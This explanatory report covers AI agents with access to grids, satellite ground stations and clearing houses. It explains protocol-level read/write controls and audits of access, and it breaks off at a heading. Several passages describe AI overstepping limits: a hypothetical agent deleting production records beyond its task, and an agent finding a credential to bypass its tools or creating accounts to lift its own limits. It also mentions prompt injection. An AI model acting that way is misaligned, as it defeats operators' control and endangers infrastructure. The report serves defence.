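# AI systems with access to several critical infrastructures: read and write permissions, cascading failures, and how access is limited, audited and withdrawn

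## Infrastructure, AI agents and permissions: the background

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose disruption would endanger public safety, the economy or national security, such as power grids, satellite networks and financial clearing systems. Software already does much of the daily work of these systems, and some operators have started to add AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools and other systems. Those calls need permission. Read access is permission to obtain data from a system without changing the system's state. Write access is permission to change its data, settings, commands, software or permissions.

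An AI system has cross-sector access when it holds credentials in two or more infrastructure sectors. A single error, compromise or bad objective could then cause failures in each of them. A single agent with operational access to a grid control room, a satellite ground station and a clearing house is hypothetical, and no known public source documents one. AI systems are used separately in different infrastructure settings, mostly in advisory roles.

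### What the three systems do, minute by minute

A grid stores little of the electricity it carries, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at that moment. Most electricity on the US grid comes from rotating machines designed to hold a frequency of 60 hertz, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. When demand exceeds supply, the machines slow down and the frequency drops. The frequency rises when supply exceeds demand, so control room staff watch for changes in either direction.

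John Phipps, who heads grid operations at the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), writes in *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* that software there recalculates power flows every five minutes so that operators are ready for the next worst-case failure. If a fire knocks out a line, the software registers the loss and flags new areas of concern. A real-time market meanwhile dispatches generators and exchanges with neighbouring grids so that no line overloads. Operators also deal with alarms, and NLR's slides on AI for control rooms, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), put a flood of them at 1,000 an hour.

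A ground station is the site on Earth that receives data from satellites and sends commands to them. A satellite in low orbit is above a given station's horizon for only minutes at a time, so they communicate in short sessions. During each session, the antenna follows the satellite across the sky, receives telemetry (readings on power, temperature, propulsion and so on) and images or other payload data, and transmits the commands the operator has queued. Weather and radio interference can disrupt a session, and cloud can block some optical links almost completely. A poor choice of station or time slot slows transfers, adds cost and delays services, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

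A clearing house stands between the parties to financial trades. Clearing is working out what each party owes, and settlement is transferring it with legal finality. Suppose bank A owes bank B 100, B owes C 80, and C owes A 70. Paying each debt separately would move 250. The clearing house nets the debts, so A pays in 30, B receives 20, C receives 10, and all three debts are settled. Throughout the day, it takes in new trades, recalculates each member's position, and checks that members have posted enough collateral. At set times, it instructs the payments. These instructions change ledger entries rather than operate physical equipment, but legal finality makes a wrong entry hard to reverse.

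### How an AI agent gets access

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other cyber security agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance for infrastructure operators. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* defines AI agents as software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes such as power flow or water treatment.

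A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program turns some of that text into calls to tools, such as a database query or a function that files a maintenance request. The tool connects to a target system, which checks who is calling. The agent therefore needs an identity, which is an account on the target system, and a credential, which is a password, key, certificate or token that proves the identity and carries its permissions. Someone at the operator creates the account, chooses the permissions and issues the credential. For example, if a utility's agent has an account that can only read outage records and the model produces an instruction to open a circuit breaker, then however well reasoned the instruction is, the control system rejects it because the account lacks permission.

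Granted access is access that an authorised person deliberately gave to the agent. Unauthorised access is anything the agent, or someone using it, reaches without such a grant, whether through a stolen key, through a software flaw, or by using a valid credential for something the grant does not cover. The two call for different defences. An operator can narrow or cancel a grant it knows about.

A third case falls between these two, and many operators may not have noticed it. An engineer installs an AI assistant on a work laptop, or the assistant arrives inside office software that the company has already approved. It runs in the engineer's authenticated session, so it can reach whatever the engineer can. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* gives a hypothetical example in which an engineer asks an agent to speed up his laptop. The agent deletes large,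 apparently unused files, including archived production records on a shared drive that the engineer had open through a remote session. The file server treats the deletions as those of a legitimate user, because the company gave the engineer access without considering the agent. *SoK*, a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), calls such unapproved or undocumented use shadow AI.

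### The layers of an industrial network

The damage an agent could do depends partly on its place in the network. Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which groups devices and computers into levels from 0 (the physical process) to 5 (business systems). CISA and its partners used these levels to sort established and potential uses of AI.

| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA and its partners list |
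|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators that touch the physical process | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process automatically | Lightweight predictive models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and supervisory software for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
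| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and operational support across a site or region | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Agents and language models that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

As of late 2025, predictive models, which learn from sensor data to forecast or classify, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agent working on an exported copy has no direct path back to the equipment. An assistant inside an engineer's remote session is an exception, since the laptop may belong to the business network while the session reaches level 2.

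The model fits a grid well and the antennas and transmitters of a ground station reasonably well. It hardly fits a clearing house, which has no physical process for the model's lower levels to control.

### How far AI has got by late 2026

Power is the best documented of the three sectors, and much of the published work concerns planning. PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, uses a Google-built tool called HyperQ to review projects' applications to connect. The tool checks, for instance, whether the applicant has proved control of its site. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." Walton (2026) reported in December, in *Machine Learning Curves*, that the Texas operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same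 kind of planning. At Duke Energy, AI agents managed by Amazon Web Services (AWS) prepare data for connection studies. AWS claims this reduces about two weeks of manual work to hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Conventional software still runs the physics simulations, and engineers make the final decisions.

A few projects come closer to live operations. In 2025 the California ISO began a pilot in which a language-model assistant examines maintenance requests, which give notice that a line or generator will be out of service. The assistant is meant to spot anomalies, work out which parts of the grid a request affects and recommend next steps. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promise that its suggestions "will remain advisory". They explain that errors would matter because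 the requests feed market operations and reliability studies, and bad data can cause trouble in real time. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that operators tested the pilot's four agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods.

Among these examples, the vendor Emerson places agents deepest. In July 2026 it announced five AI agents embedded in Ovation, its automation platform for power and water plants (Emerson, 2026). One explains why a turbine's start-up sequence has stalled, and another ranks alarms when many arrive at once. Emerson states that the agents make recommendations and that operators keep command. The agents sit among the alarm and control screens, some way below the business networks where CISA and its partners had placed them eight months earlier. The agencies were giving examples and did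 not forbid lower placements. Emerson's product does suggest that agents will not stay for long at the levels that were usual in 2025.

Much other work is still research. NREL, the US national laboratory now called NLR, developed eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for control rooms, and called the work the first research effort of its kind. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing AWS tools in its own operations centre. The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects in July 2026. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* notes several on grid operations, including the Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI's) "agentic grid engine" for local distribution networks. EPRI is also developing a common method for judging whether an AI application is ready for operational use. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists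 PJM, Duke Energy and NERC, the North American reliability body, among the initiative's founding members.

These examples are the ones companies chose to publish, so they are best read as a minimum. Regulators do not think they have complete information either. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first reports, due within 60 days, must contain a complete inventory of uses, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a similar review in October. In WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), he said he knows that utilities in the state use AI, but that the extent and scope are not public. Some utilities may not know either. An expert quoted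 by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, doubted that most could reconstruct what an AI system had read or done.

In satellite operations, the AI used on the ground is again mostly advisory. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research body, and Google Public Sector have built a proof of concept that combines telemetry, payload and ground station data in one view and checks for unusual behaviour. Operators evaluate its recommendations and choose the response, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*. Constellation Space, a start-up, released software in October 2026 that forecasts link quality one to five minutes ahead so that operators can pick better stations and time slots. The company claims up to 36% more data per contact. Inc. Russia reports that it plans to automate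 scheduling only gradually and that operators keep control for now. Halliwell (2026), in the opinion piece *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, also describes AI help with large satellite fleets as still to come.

One experiment went much further, though not through a ground station. Mediasat's *Військові США передали керування супутником штучному інтелекту просто на орбіті* (2026) describes how the US Air Force Research Laboratory had a neural network control a satellite's orientation in orbit, processing sensor readings and choosing actions in real time. The model ran on board and had one narrow job, so it was very different from a general agent with credentials in an operator's network.

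The evidence is thinnest for clearing and settlement. Thapa and colleagues list financial services among the sectors that increasingly use frontier AI (large, general-purpose models and the agents built on them). That sector is very broad, so its inclusion does not show that any agent nets obligations or releases payments.

### What comes closest to one agent in all three

Some suppliers already work in more than one sector. Google works in two of the three, with separate tools for different jobs: HyperQ at PJM and the satellite proof of concept. AWS supplies the agents at Duke Energy and, according to Constellation Space, is a customer of that start-up. Emerson sells the same control platform to power and water plants. Air Space Intelligence (2026), which had already sold AI to airlines and the US Air Force, announced in May that it would bring its planning software to the utility National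 Grid. None of these arrangements shows one agent holding credentials across its supplier's customers, and none includes a clearing house.

Separate customers can share the same model, the cloud it runs on, the libraries that connect it to tools, and the channel that delivers updates. Thapa and colleagues call this the AI supply chain and warn that a compromise in it can expose otherwise independent organisations together. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that failures may become correlated across institutions that depend on the same models or infrastructure. Their paper is a conceptual analysis of extreme scenarios, which they distinguish from established forecasts.

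The engineer's assistant may have operational access through the engineer's session, but usually at only one company. If a contractor maintained systems for both a utility and a satellite operator and used the same assistant in both sessions, the assistant would have access across sectors without anyone having decided to grant it.

Two terms distinguish the ways these arrangements would fail. A cascade is a failure in one component or sector that causes failures in others that depend on it. In a motorway pile-up, for example, one driver brakes hard, the car behind hits him, and a third car hits the second. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or weakness, without one causing the next, as when black ice sends five cars off the road without any of them touching.

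A blackout that takes a ground station offline once its batteries run down is a cascading failure. If a faulty model update misleads a utility's assistant and a satellite operator's assistant on the same morning, that is a common-cause failure, which can happen even if the two companies have no physical or contractual link. Thapa and colleagues instead count common models among the routes by which a cascade can spread. They include them because a map of purely physical dependencies may not show these connections, a reason that applies whichever term is used.

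## What read and write permissions cover in a grid, a ground station and a clearing house

Read and write access mean the same thing in every sector, but the operations they permit differ. A write can open a circuit breaker, fire a satellite's thruster or move money between banks. Some protocols for these operations separate reading from writing and check who is sending the request. Others do only one of these or neither, so an operator who wants to give an AI agent read-only access has to add the missing checks elsewhere.

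### The grid: measurements, set-points and breakers

DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) describes how a utility's control centre exchanges messages with small computers in its substations. The substation reports the current, the voltage and whether breakers are open or closed. The control centre sends commands to open or close a breaker, and it also sends set-points, which are target values (a voltage, for example) that local equipment then holds. Collecting the reports is a read, and sending a command or a set-point is a write.

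Modbus, a protocol that industrial devices have used since 1979, distinguishes reads from writes by function code, a number in every request that specifies the action. In Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006), code 3 reads a group of holding registers (memory slots for 16-bit numbers) and code 6 writes a value to one of them. The specification also sorts a device's data into four tables. Discrete inputs (single on-or-off values) and input registers are read-only, while coils (also on-or-off values) and holding registers can be read and written.

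These labels do not guarantee that a read-only value cannot be changed. Modbus-IDA lets manufacturers map all four tables to the same memory and calls this very common, so a value that is read-only under one function code may be writable under another. Manufacturers can also add their own function codes, numbered 65 to 72 and 100 to 110. The number does not show whether such a code reads or writes, so a cautiously configured filter has to block it until the manufacturer's documentation shows what it does.

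A basic Modbus frame contains an address, a function code, data and an error check, but nothing that proves who sent it. The error check detects corruption on the line, but any sender can calculate it. Before acting, the device checks that it supports the function, that the data address exists and that the value is acceptable, but it does not check the sender. An AI agent that can send arbitrary messages to such a device therefore has write access to it, even if the agent's account is labelled "read-only".

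Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021) closes this gap by sending the same requests through TLS, the encryption that protects web pages. Each client presents a certificate that can name its role, for example "operator". The device's authorisation function checks every request against that role's permissions and returns an error if the request is not allowed. Manufacturers set the rules for each role, and the specification makes enforcing them optional, so an operator certificate may permit more on one maker's device than on another's. The secure protocol has not replaced the old one, and Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* offers both.

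### Select-before-operate, and what it does not check

DNP3, which EPRI calls the most widely used utility protocol in North America, has a two-step safeguard for operating breakers and other outputs. The control centre first sends a select message naming the output and the intended action. The substation computer arms the output but activates it only when a matching operate message arrives, as Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* explains. If a fault garbles the select message so that it names breaker 12 instead of breaker 21, the operate message for breaker 21 doesn't match, and neither breaker moves. DNP3 also has a direct-operate command, which skips the select step.

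IEC 61850 is an international standard for substation automation. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* lists its five settings for a controllable object. "Status only" lets a client read the object's state but not operate it. The other four combine direct control or select-before-operate with "normal" or "enhanced" security. Selecting an object reserves it, so that only the client that selected it can then change its state, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*. Direct control doesn't reserve the object, so it cannot prevent conflicts when several clients send commands at once, according to *IEC 61850 control model*, part of the documentation for the control-room software WinCC OA.

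"Enhanced" here means that the device sends a final message reporting whether the operation worked. NettedAutomation (2015), a consultancy that specialises in the standard, points out that this has nothing to do with cyber security. Protection against forged commands comes from a separate series of standards, IEC 62351, which IEC's *61850 cybersecurity* maps to the various grid protocols.

Select-before-operate catches garbled and conflicting commands, but it is not an approval step. The same client sends both the select and the operate messages, so an AI agent with permission to operate a breaker can send both within a second, even when the decision to operate it is a bad one.

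*DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) is designed to block forged commands. When a request would operate equipment or change a setting, the substation computer holds it and replies with a challenge that contains random data. The control centre uses a secret key to calculate a short code, called a message authentication code (MAC), from this data, the request and the user's number. The substation computer does the same calculation and carries out the request only if the results match. Someone without the key cannot produce the code. Replaying an old exchange also fails, because the random data changes each time. The mechanism does not encrypt anything, so an eavesdropper can still read the measurements.

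Under this standard, authentication is mandatory for write, select and operate requests, and for restarting a device or opening a file. It is optional for read requests and for some requests that change a device's state. One of these is freeze-and-clear, which stores a meter's running total and resets the counter to zero. If a utility protected only the mandatory functions, anyone connected to the line could send a freeze-and-clear request without authenticating.

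Each user at the control centre can have a separate number and separate keys, so a substation computer could distinguish an AI agent from human users. Users can also have different roles. WinCC OA's *Secure Authentication* describes a viewer role that may only monitor data. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2020), part 8 of the IEC 62351 series, assigns roles to software applications and automated systems as well as to people. IEC published a second edition in July 2026.

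### A market bid is also a write

An agent can change the output of power plants without sending them commands. In a wholesale electricity market, generators submit offers, and the market software accepts the cheapest ones until they meet demand. In the simplest design, every accepted generator receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer.

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts (MW) for an hour and there are three plants of 60 MW each. Plant A offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B at $30 and plant C at $90. The software takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, the price is $30, and buyers pay $3,000. If an agent that manages B's offers enters $300 instead of $30, the software takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from C, the price becomes $90, and buyers pay $9,000.

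The agent had permission to change one number in one company's offer. The change kept B idle, started C and tripled the bill for every buyer. Market operators limit such price increases by capping offers and screening them for abuse. But a high offer can be genuine when fuel is scarce, so the software cannot reject it on price alone. An inventory of an agent's write permissions therefore has to include trading accounts as well as control systems.

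### The ground station: telemetry, telecommands and the station itself

Satellite operators have a clearer division between read and write access. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common data standards, defines the delivery of telemetry and the forwarding of telecommands (commands addressed to a satellite) as separate services, and a station can provide one without the other. An agent whose account covers only the telemetry service receives data from the satellite but has no channel for sending it commands.

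Before a ground station can receive data from a satellite, someone has to book the antenna, point it, and set the modem, which converts between radio signals and data, to the right frequency and data rate. An agent that manages telemetry collection may therefore need write access to the station's schedule and equipment, even if it never commands the satellite. A wrong modem setting can lose a session's data, and a new user account can let in someone with command access. A permission list that covers only telecommands omits these changes to the station.

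Telecommands, unlike most grid commands, often take effect after contact has ended. Sessions with a satellite in low orbit are short, so operators commonly upload a timetable of commands for it to carry out later. The agent or person who uploads the timetable needs write access for only a few minutes, but the satellite may act on it for days.

CCSDS's Space Data Link Security Protocol, first issued in 2015, provides the authentication. It protects frames, which are the blocks of data that travel over the radio link. The two ends share what the standard calls a security association: a record of the algorithm, the secret key and the sequence numbers they will use. To send a telecommand, the ground software does the following:

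- It builds the frame and adds a number that identifies the security association, together with the next sequence number.
- It calculates a MAC from the frame and the secret key, and attaches it to the end.
- The station transmits the result.

The satellite looks up the security association and repeats the calculation. It discards the frame if the codes differ or if the sequence number falls outside the expected range. If the last frame it accepted was number 4,120, it rejects a recording of frame 4,118 even though that frame's code was once valid. The sequence number protects against replayed messages, as the random challenge does in DNP3, but without an exchange of messages, which would be impractical with a probe whose signals take hours to arrive.

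A valid message authentication code (MAC) proves that the frame came from a holder of the key and that nobody altered or replayed it, but it does not show which person or program decided to send the command. If mission-control software attaches a MAC to everything in its outgoing queue, an AI agent that can add a command to the queue has the same power over the satellite as a human controller, because the satellite cannot distinguish between their commands.

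What an agent can do from a ground station depends partly on where the key that authenticates commands is held. If the control centre holds the key and the station only relays finished frames, an agent with full control of the station can block or delay commands but cannot forge them. If the station holds the key, control of the station may be enough to command the satellite. CCSDS standards are voluntary, so a given satellite may use the CCSDS protocol, a proprietary one or no command authentication.

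### The clearing house: statements, instructions and finality

Many payment and clearing systems use ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. A camt.052 message is a report on an account during the day, and a camt.053 message is a statement, usually for the end of the day. An agent that only receives these messages is reading. It is writing when it sends a payment between institutions, using a message whose code starts with "pacs". A pacs.008 message transfers money on behalf of customers, and a pacs.009 message transfers it between financial institutions themselves.

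The prefixes are a poor guide to permissions, though. "Camt" stands for cash management, and the family includes messages that move liquidity between accounts (camt.050), change limits or cancel queued payments. If an operator assumed that camt messages were all reports and let an agent send any of them, the agent would gain several kinds of write permission, so the operator has to grant message types individually.

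The usual safeguard for payments divides the work between a maker, who enters an instruction, and a checker, who reviews and releases it. The software prevents one account from doing both for the same payment. Select-before-operate lacks this approval step, because it requires a second message but no second decision.

An AI agent fits fairly naturally into the maker's role, since it can prepare instructions but no money moves until a person releases them. Problems start if the operator gives the checker's role to another agent. The software requires only two accounts, but if both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading invoice, they may well make the same mistake. The operator is then still following the rule formally, but the second check is no longer independent. A hurried human who approves everything the agent prepares weakens the rule in much the same way.

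After release, settlement finality, the legal point after which a transfer is unconditional and irrevocable, limits what anyone can undo. Under the European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998, the rules of each protected system set when a participant can no longer revoke an order. Orders that entered the system before a participant's insolvency proceedings began remain binding on everyone else, including the liquidator. Under international principles that central banks and securities regulators issued in 2012, clearing and settlement systems should reach finality by the end of the value date (the day on which payment is due).

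Finality is this strict so that one bank's failure or error can't undo everyone's payments. In the earlier example, bank A pays in 30, B receives 20 and C receives 10. If a court could take back A's payment the next day, nothing would fund the money that B and C received. They may already have used it to pay others, and those payments would be in doubt too.

Settlement finality also covers mistaken payments. Suppose an agent enters A's payment as 300 instead of 30, the checker misses it, and the system settles. A's bank can send a camt.056 message to request cancellation, and the recipient can return the money in a new payment, a pacs.004. If the recipient refuses or has become insolvent, A may have to go to court. Reversing a wrong payment usually requires the recipient's cooperation, whereas an operator can close a wrongly opened breaker without anyone's consent, although customers may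 have lost power in the meantime.

### Six levels of permission

"Read" and "write" are too coarse for deciding what an AI agent may do. Read permission often lets the holder copy data as well as view it, and the system's own controls don't protect the copies. *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) of access to the US Treasury's payment systems, describes an employee who had access to "view, copy, and print" data in three systems. GAO separately lists permission to create, modify and delete data, and found that the employee had temporarily received it for one system by mistake.

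The ladder below divides access into six levels. The examples are stylised, and real products draw the boundaries in different places.

| Permission | Grid | Ground station | Clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. View | See line flows and breaker positions on a screen | See live telemetry during a session | See members' positions and collateral |
| 2. Copy out | Export the network model or a year of measurements | Download the telemetry archive | Download members' account statements |
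| 3. Propose | Draft a switching plan for an operator to approve | Draft a command timetable for a controller to review | Enter a payment as maker |
| 4. Execute within limits | Move a voltage set-point within a fixed band | Send commands from an approved list during a booked session | Return excess collateral up to a fixed amount |
| 5. Change configuration | Change alarm thresholds or the width of the set-point band | Change modem settings or the approved command list | Change a member's exposure limit or the amount that needs a checker |
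| 6. Grant permissions to others | Create a control-room account or assign its role | Issue a command key or a station account | Appoint makers and checkers |

Permission to change configuration or grant access deserves more attention than permission to send any one command, even though a single command can do permanent damage, such as using up a satellite's fuel. An agent that can change configuration or grant access can remove the limits on its other permissions. Suppose an agent may release up to 20 collateral payments a day of at most $10,000 each. It can misdirect at most $200,000 a day, and the clearing house knows that figure in advance. If the agent can also raise the limit, $200,000 is no longer the maximum, and the software will not block the larger payments because they are valid under the new setting.

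Configuration changes also affect people who never use the agent. If it raises an alarm threshold in a control room, every operator on every shift loses the warning until someone notices, whereas the error in a wrong payment is limited to that payment.

Permission to grant access is broader still, because an agent that can create accounts can give a new account any power it lacks itself. For example, an agent with no right to view telemetry or move a set-point could assign that right to another account it controls. The new account may also keep working after the operator cancels the agent's own. In a clearing house, anyone who can appoint both makers and checkers can create a pair of accounts that approve each other's payments.

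Protocols differ in how tightly they control changes to permissions and configuration. In *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5*, ordinary users cannot add or remove users or change their permissions. A central authority for the whole organisation must certify these changes, and the control centre only passes them on. The basic Modbus protocol does not separate operating a device from configuring it. A holding register may contain a set-point in one device and a configuration value in another, and the same function code writes to both. To allow one and block the other, an engineer needs to know what the manufacturer put at each address.

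### Where a permission takes effect

A utility that wants an agent to read a breaker's position but never operate it can enforce this limit in several places, and most utilities would use more than one.

The device itself is the closest point to the equipment where access can be limited. An engineer can configure the breaker's control object as status only, so that remote commands fail. Many substations also have a physical switch between local and remote control. These settings are hard to bypass from a distance, but status only blocks human operators' remote commands as well as the agent's. Similarly, an engineer can turn off DNP3's authentication for a particular connection, but the standard forbids changing that setting remotely.

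Modbus's secure version and DNP3's authentication can identify who sent a command, so a device can accept an operate command from a human controller and refuse the same command from the agent. This works only if the device receives a separate identity for each. In DNP3, a control centre can send requests from several users under one default user number. If the agent and the operators share this number, the substation computer cannot apply different rules to their requests.

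The control-room or payment application has more information about the purpose of a request than a field device does. It can compare a payment with a limit, require a second person's approval, or allow a switching plan only during approved maintenance. But it can apply these rules only to requests that pass through it. If the agent can also reach the substation network directly and the breaker's controller uses basic Modbus, the agent can bypass the application's rules.

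A gateway between the agent and the target system passes on only certain requests. It can protect old equipment that has no authentication, for instance by allowing only the Modbus function codes for reading data. A one-way data link enforces read-only access physically, for all traffic. If the agent and the device encrypt their connection end to end with the secure version of Modbus, the gateway cannot read the function code unless it decrypts the traffic, which makes it another machine that holds valuable keys.

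The program around the model can also act as a gateway if it holds the credential and gives the model only read-only tools. The model can then output a request to open a breaker, but no tool would carry it out. This works only if the model cannot get the credential another way. An agent that can run its own code on the same computer might find the credential in a file and connect without the tools.

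An engineer can also write "never operate the breaker" in the agent's instructions. This takes little effort and probably prevents some errors, but it is not a permission, because the credential still allows the command and the control system will still accept it. Only the model's tendency to follow the instruction prevents the command. That may fail because the model misunderstands the situation or because of prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it reads as a new instruction. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems into bypassing guardrails, and that access control, auditing and encryption therefore still apply. To check whether the agent has write access, an engineer can send the forbidden command to a simulator with the agent's credential, without using the model, and see whether the simulated breaker opens.

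## How read-only access can still cause harm

An agent with read-only access can still do harm, even if a simulator rejects every forbidden command during testing. It may disclose what it reads, disrupt old equipment with its queries, or mislead the people who act on its advice. The test may also not match the agent's real access, because permissions change and labels can be wrong.

### When "read-only" includes write permission

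The best-documented case involved people, not an AI system. In early 2025, the US Treasury gave access to the government's payment systems to two employees on its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) team, part of a Trump administration programme to modernise federal technology. On 4 February, the Treasury Department (2025) wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that staff on the project would have "read-only access" to the systems' coded data. The Government Accountability Office later found that one employee's account had write permission for about a day.

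The account covered three systems at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. Agencies enter batches of payments in the Secure Payment System, which follows the maker and checker rule. The Payment Automation Manager then validates the batches and organises them for payment through the Federal Reserve, and the Central Accounting Reporting System produces reports afterwards. In fiscal year 2025, the bureau made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026).

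The error began with a request ticket that the requester amended several times, switching between "read-only" and "read/write" for the Secure Payment System. The last entry before approval was "read/write". On 31 January, a confused administrator gave the account read/write permission, so it could change payment data, including amounts. IT staff noticed the mistake and corrected it on 1 February. GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed any data. Officials said the employee could not have done so because the bureau did not provide login details until 5 February, during a guided walkthrough.

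The Treasury's letter was therefore accurate about the account on the day it was sent, but it left out the earlier error. At a House hearing after GAO's report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said "it was read only" and that the team had no ability to edit, according to Mediaite's *‘You’re in Charge!’ House Democrat Presses Defiant Scott Bessent*. If the officials are right about the login details, the employee could not edit, but the account had permission to. This distinction would provide little protection with an AI agent, because an agent already at work usually has its credential and could use a mistaken permission within seconds.

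The Treasury Office of Inspector General attributed the mistaken grant of write access to human error and did not count it as a finding, since nobody had used the permission. GAO did count it as one, because the bureau had no process for comparing the access it granted with the access it had approved. GAO's approach is safer for AI agents, as the next mistaken grant could go to an account in constant use. In a July letter to Bessent, Warren and Wyden (2026) asked whether write access would have been acceptable if the requester had really wanted it. They also wrote that the employee's improper access lasted "over a year", but according to GAO's dates it lasted about a week, from 31 January until the employee resigned on 6 February.

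The actual leak required neither write permission nor the employee's account on the payment systems. On 30 January, a day before receiving access to the payment data, the employee emailed two DOGE staff at another agency a spreadsheet of payments by the US Agency for International Development to over 350 named people. A colleague had obtained the file by asking a member of the bureau's staff. The spreadsheet had a password, but the email contained it. The bureau's data-loss prevention software, which scans outgoing messages for sensitive information, did not stop the email because staff had configured it mainly to catch personal data going to recipients outside the federal government. Staff discovered the email only when they examined the employee's laptop after the employee resigned.

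GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented five of 14 selected security controls. It recommended that the bureau:

- define the background screening that people must pass before they get broad access to payment data;
- require security and privacy training before that access;
- verify that people have signed the security rules first;
- verify that the access granted matches the access approved;
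- hold exit interviews and obtain signed data-protection documents even when someone leaves unexpectedly;
- block emails that take unencrypted payment information outside the bureau, or extend its reviews to emails sent to other federal agencies.

The bureau agreed to the recommendations on training, email, and matching access to approvals, but did not say whether it agreed with the other three. The checks on granted access and outgoing data would apply almost unchanged to an AI agent.

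GAO could reconstruct the account's permissions because the bureau had kept tickets and logs. DOGE teams also had access to more than 23 systems at four other agencies, but GAO could not determine the level of access from what those agencies provided, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

### Read-only labels on agent tools

An agent's tools can also be wrongly labeled as read-only. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets an agent's program discover and call tools. Since March 2025, developers have been able to annotate a tool with readOnlyHint, which indicates that the tool does not change anything. The protocol does not enforce this. Under its specification, the annotation is a hint that may be wrong, and client programs should not base decisions on it unless they trust the server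 that supplies the tool.

A tool wrongly labelled read-only can be more dangerous than one with no label, because a client program may ask a person to confirm each change but let read-only tools run without asking. Suppose a tool fetches outage records, and its developer correctly labels it read-only. A later version also marks each record as "reviewed", but the developer forgets to update the label. The agent now changes every record it fetches, and nobody is asked to confirm.

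Sometimes the developer tries to enforce the limit but makes a mistake. In 2025, researchers at the security company Datadog described such a flaw in an open-source connector between AI agents and PostgreSQL databases. The connector put the database into read-only mode before running each query. But it accepted several statements in one query, and the first could end read-only mode before the next ran. The fix made the database accept only one statement at a time.

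Even before the fix, an operator could have prevented unwanted changes by giving the connector a database account without write permission. PostgreSQL would then have rejected those changes regardless of what the connector did. This is a good reason to enforce read-only access in the target system and to treat labels and connectors as additional protection.

### Copying and combining data

Data that seems harmless in each system can become sensitive when combined. Suppose a network diagram shows that two power lines supply a district. A maintenance calendar shows that one line will be out of service on Tuesday, and live measurements show that the other runs close to its limit on hot afternoons. Anyone with all three knows that a single fault on Tuesday afternoon could black out the district.

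Data from other sectors adds detail. A clearing house's payment positions might show that a member in the district has a large payment due at four o'clock and little cash to spare. A ground station's schedule might show that a satellite operator in the same district has no other station available that afternoon. Each organisation may consider its own data only moderately sensitive, because none sees all the data combined.

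Access reviews can easily miss what data sources reveal in combination. A reviewer who separately approves each of an agent's ten sources makes ten decisions, but those sources form 45 pairs and many more larger combinations. Nobody can examine them all, though a reviewer can at least ask what the few most sensitive sources would reveal together.

Data that reveals very little on its own can reveal much more when combined, as the fitness company Strava showed by accident. In November 2017, it published a world map of its users' exercise routes without their names. Two months later, a student noticed that in some remote areas the routes traced the outlines of military bases.

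The Treasury leak raises the same problem. The bureau rated it "low risk" partly because the spreadsheet contained no addresses, dates of birth or Social Security numbers. That rating is reasonable for the spreadsheet alone, but someone with a second file that matched the names to addresses would have learned much more from the two together than from either one.

CISA and its partners warn that centralising operational data for AI gives attackers information they can use to cause more targeted physical effects. They consider network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents especially valuable because these remain useful for a long time. Live voltage or pressure readings lose their value faster, but a model trained on them may retain some of the information. An agent can also spread data without a model being trained on it. Its summary of ten sources may go to someone with permission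 to see only one of them, and copies may remain in its logs even after the operator cancels its access.

### Queries that disrupt equipment

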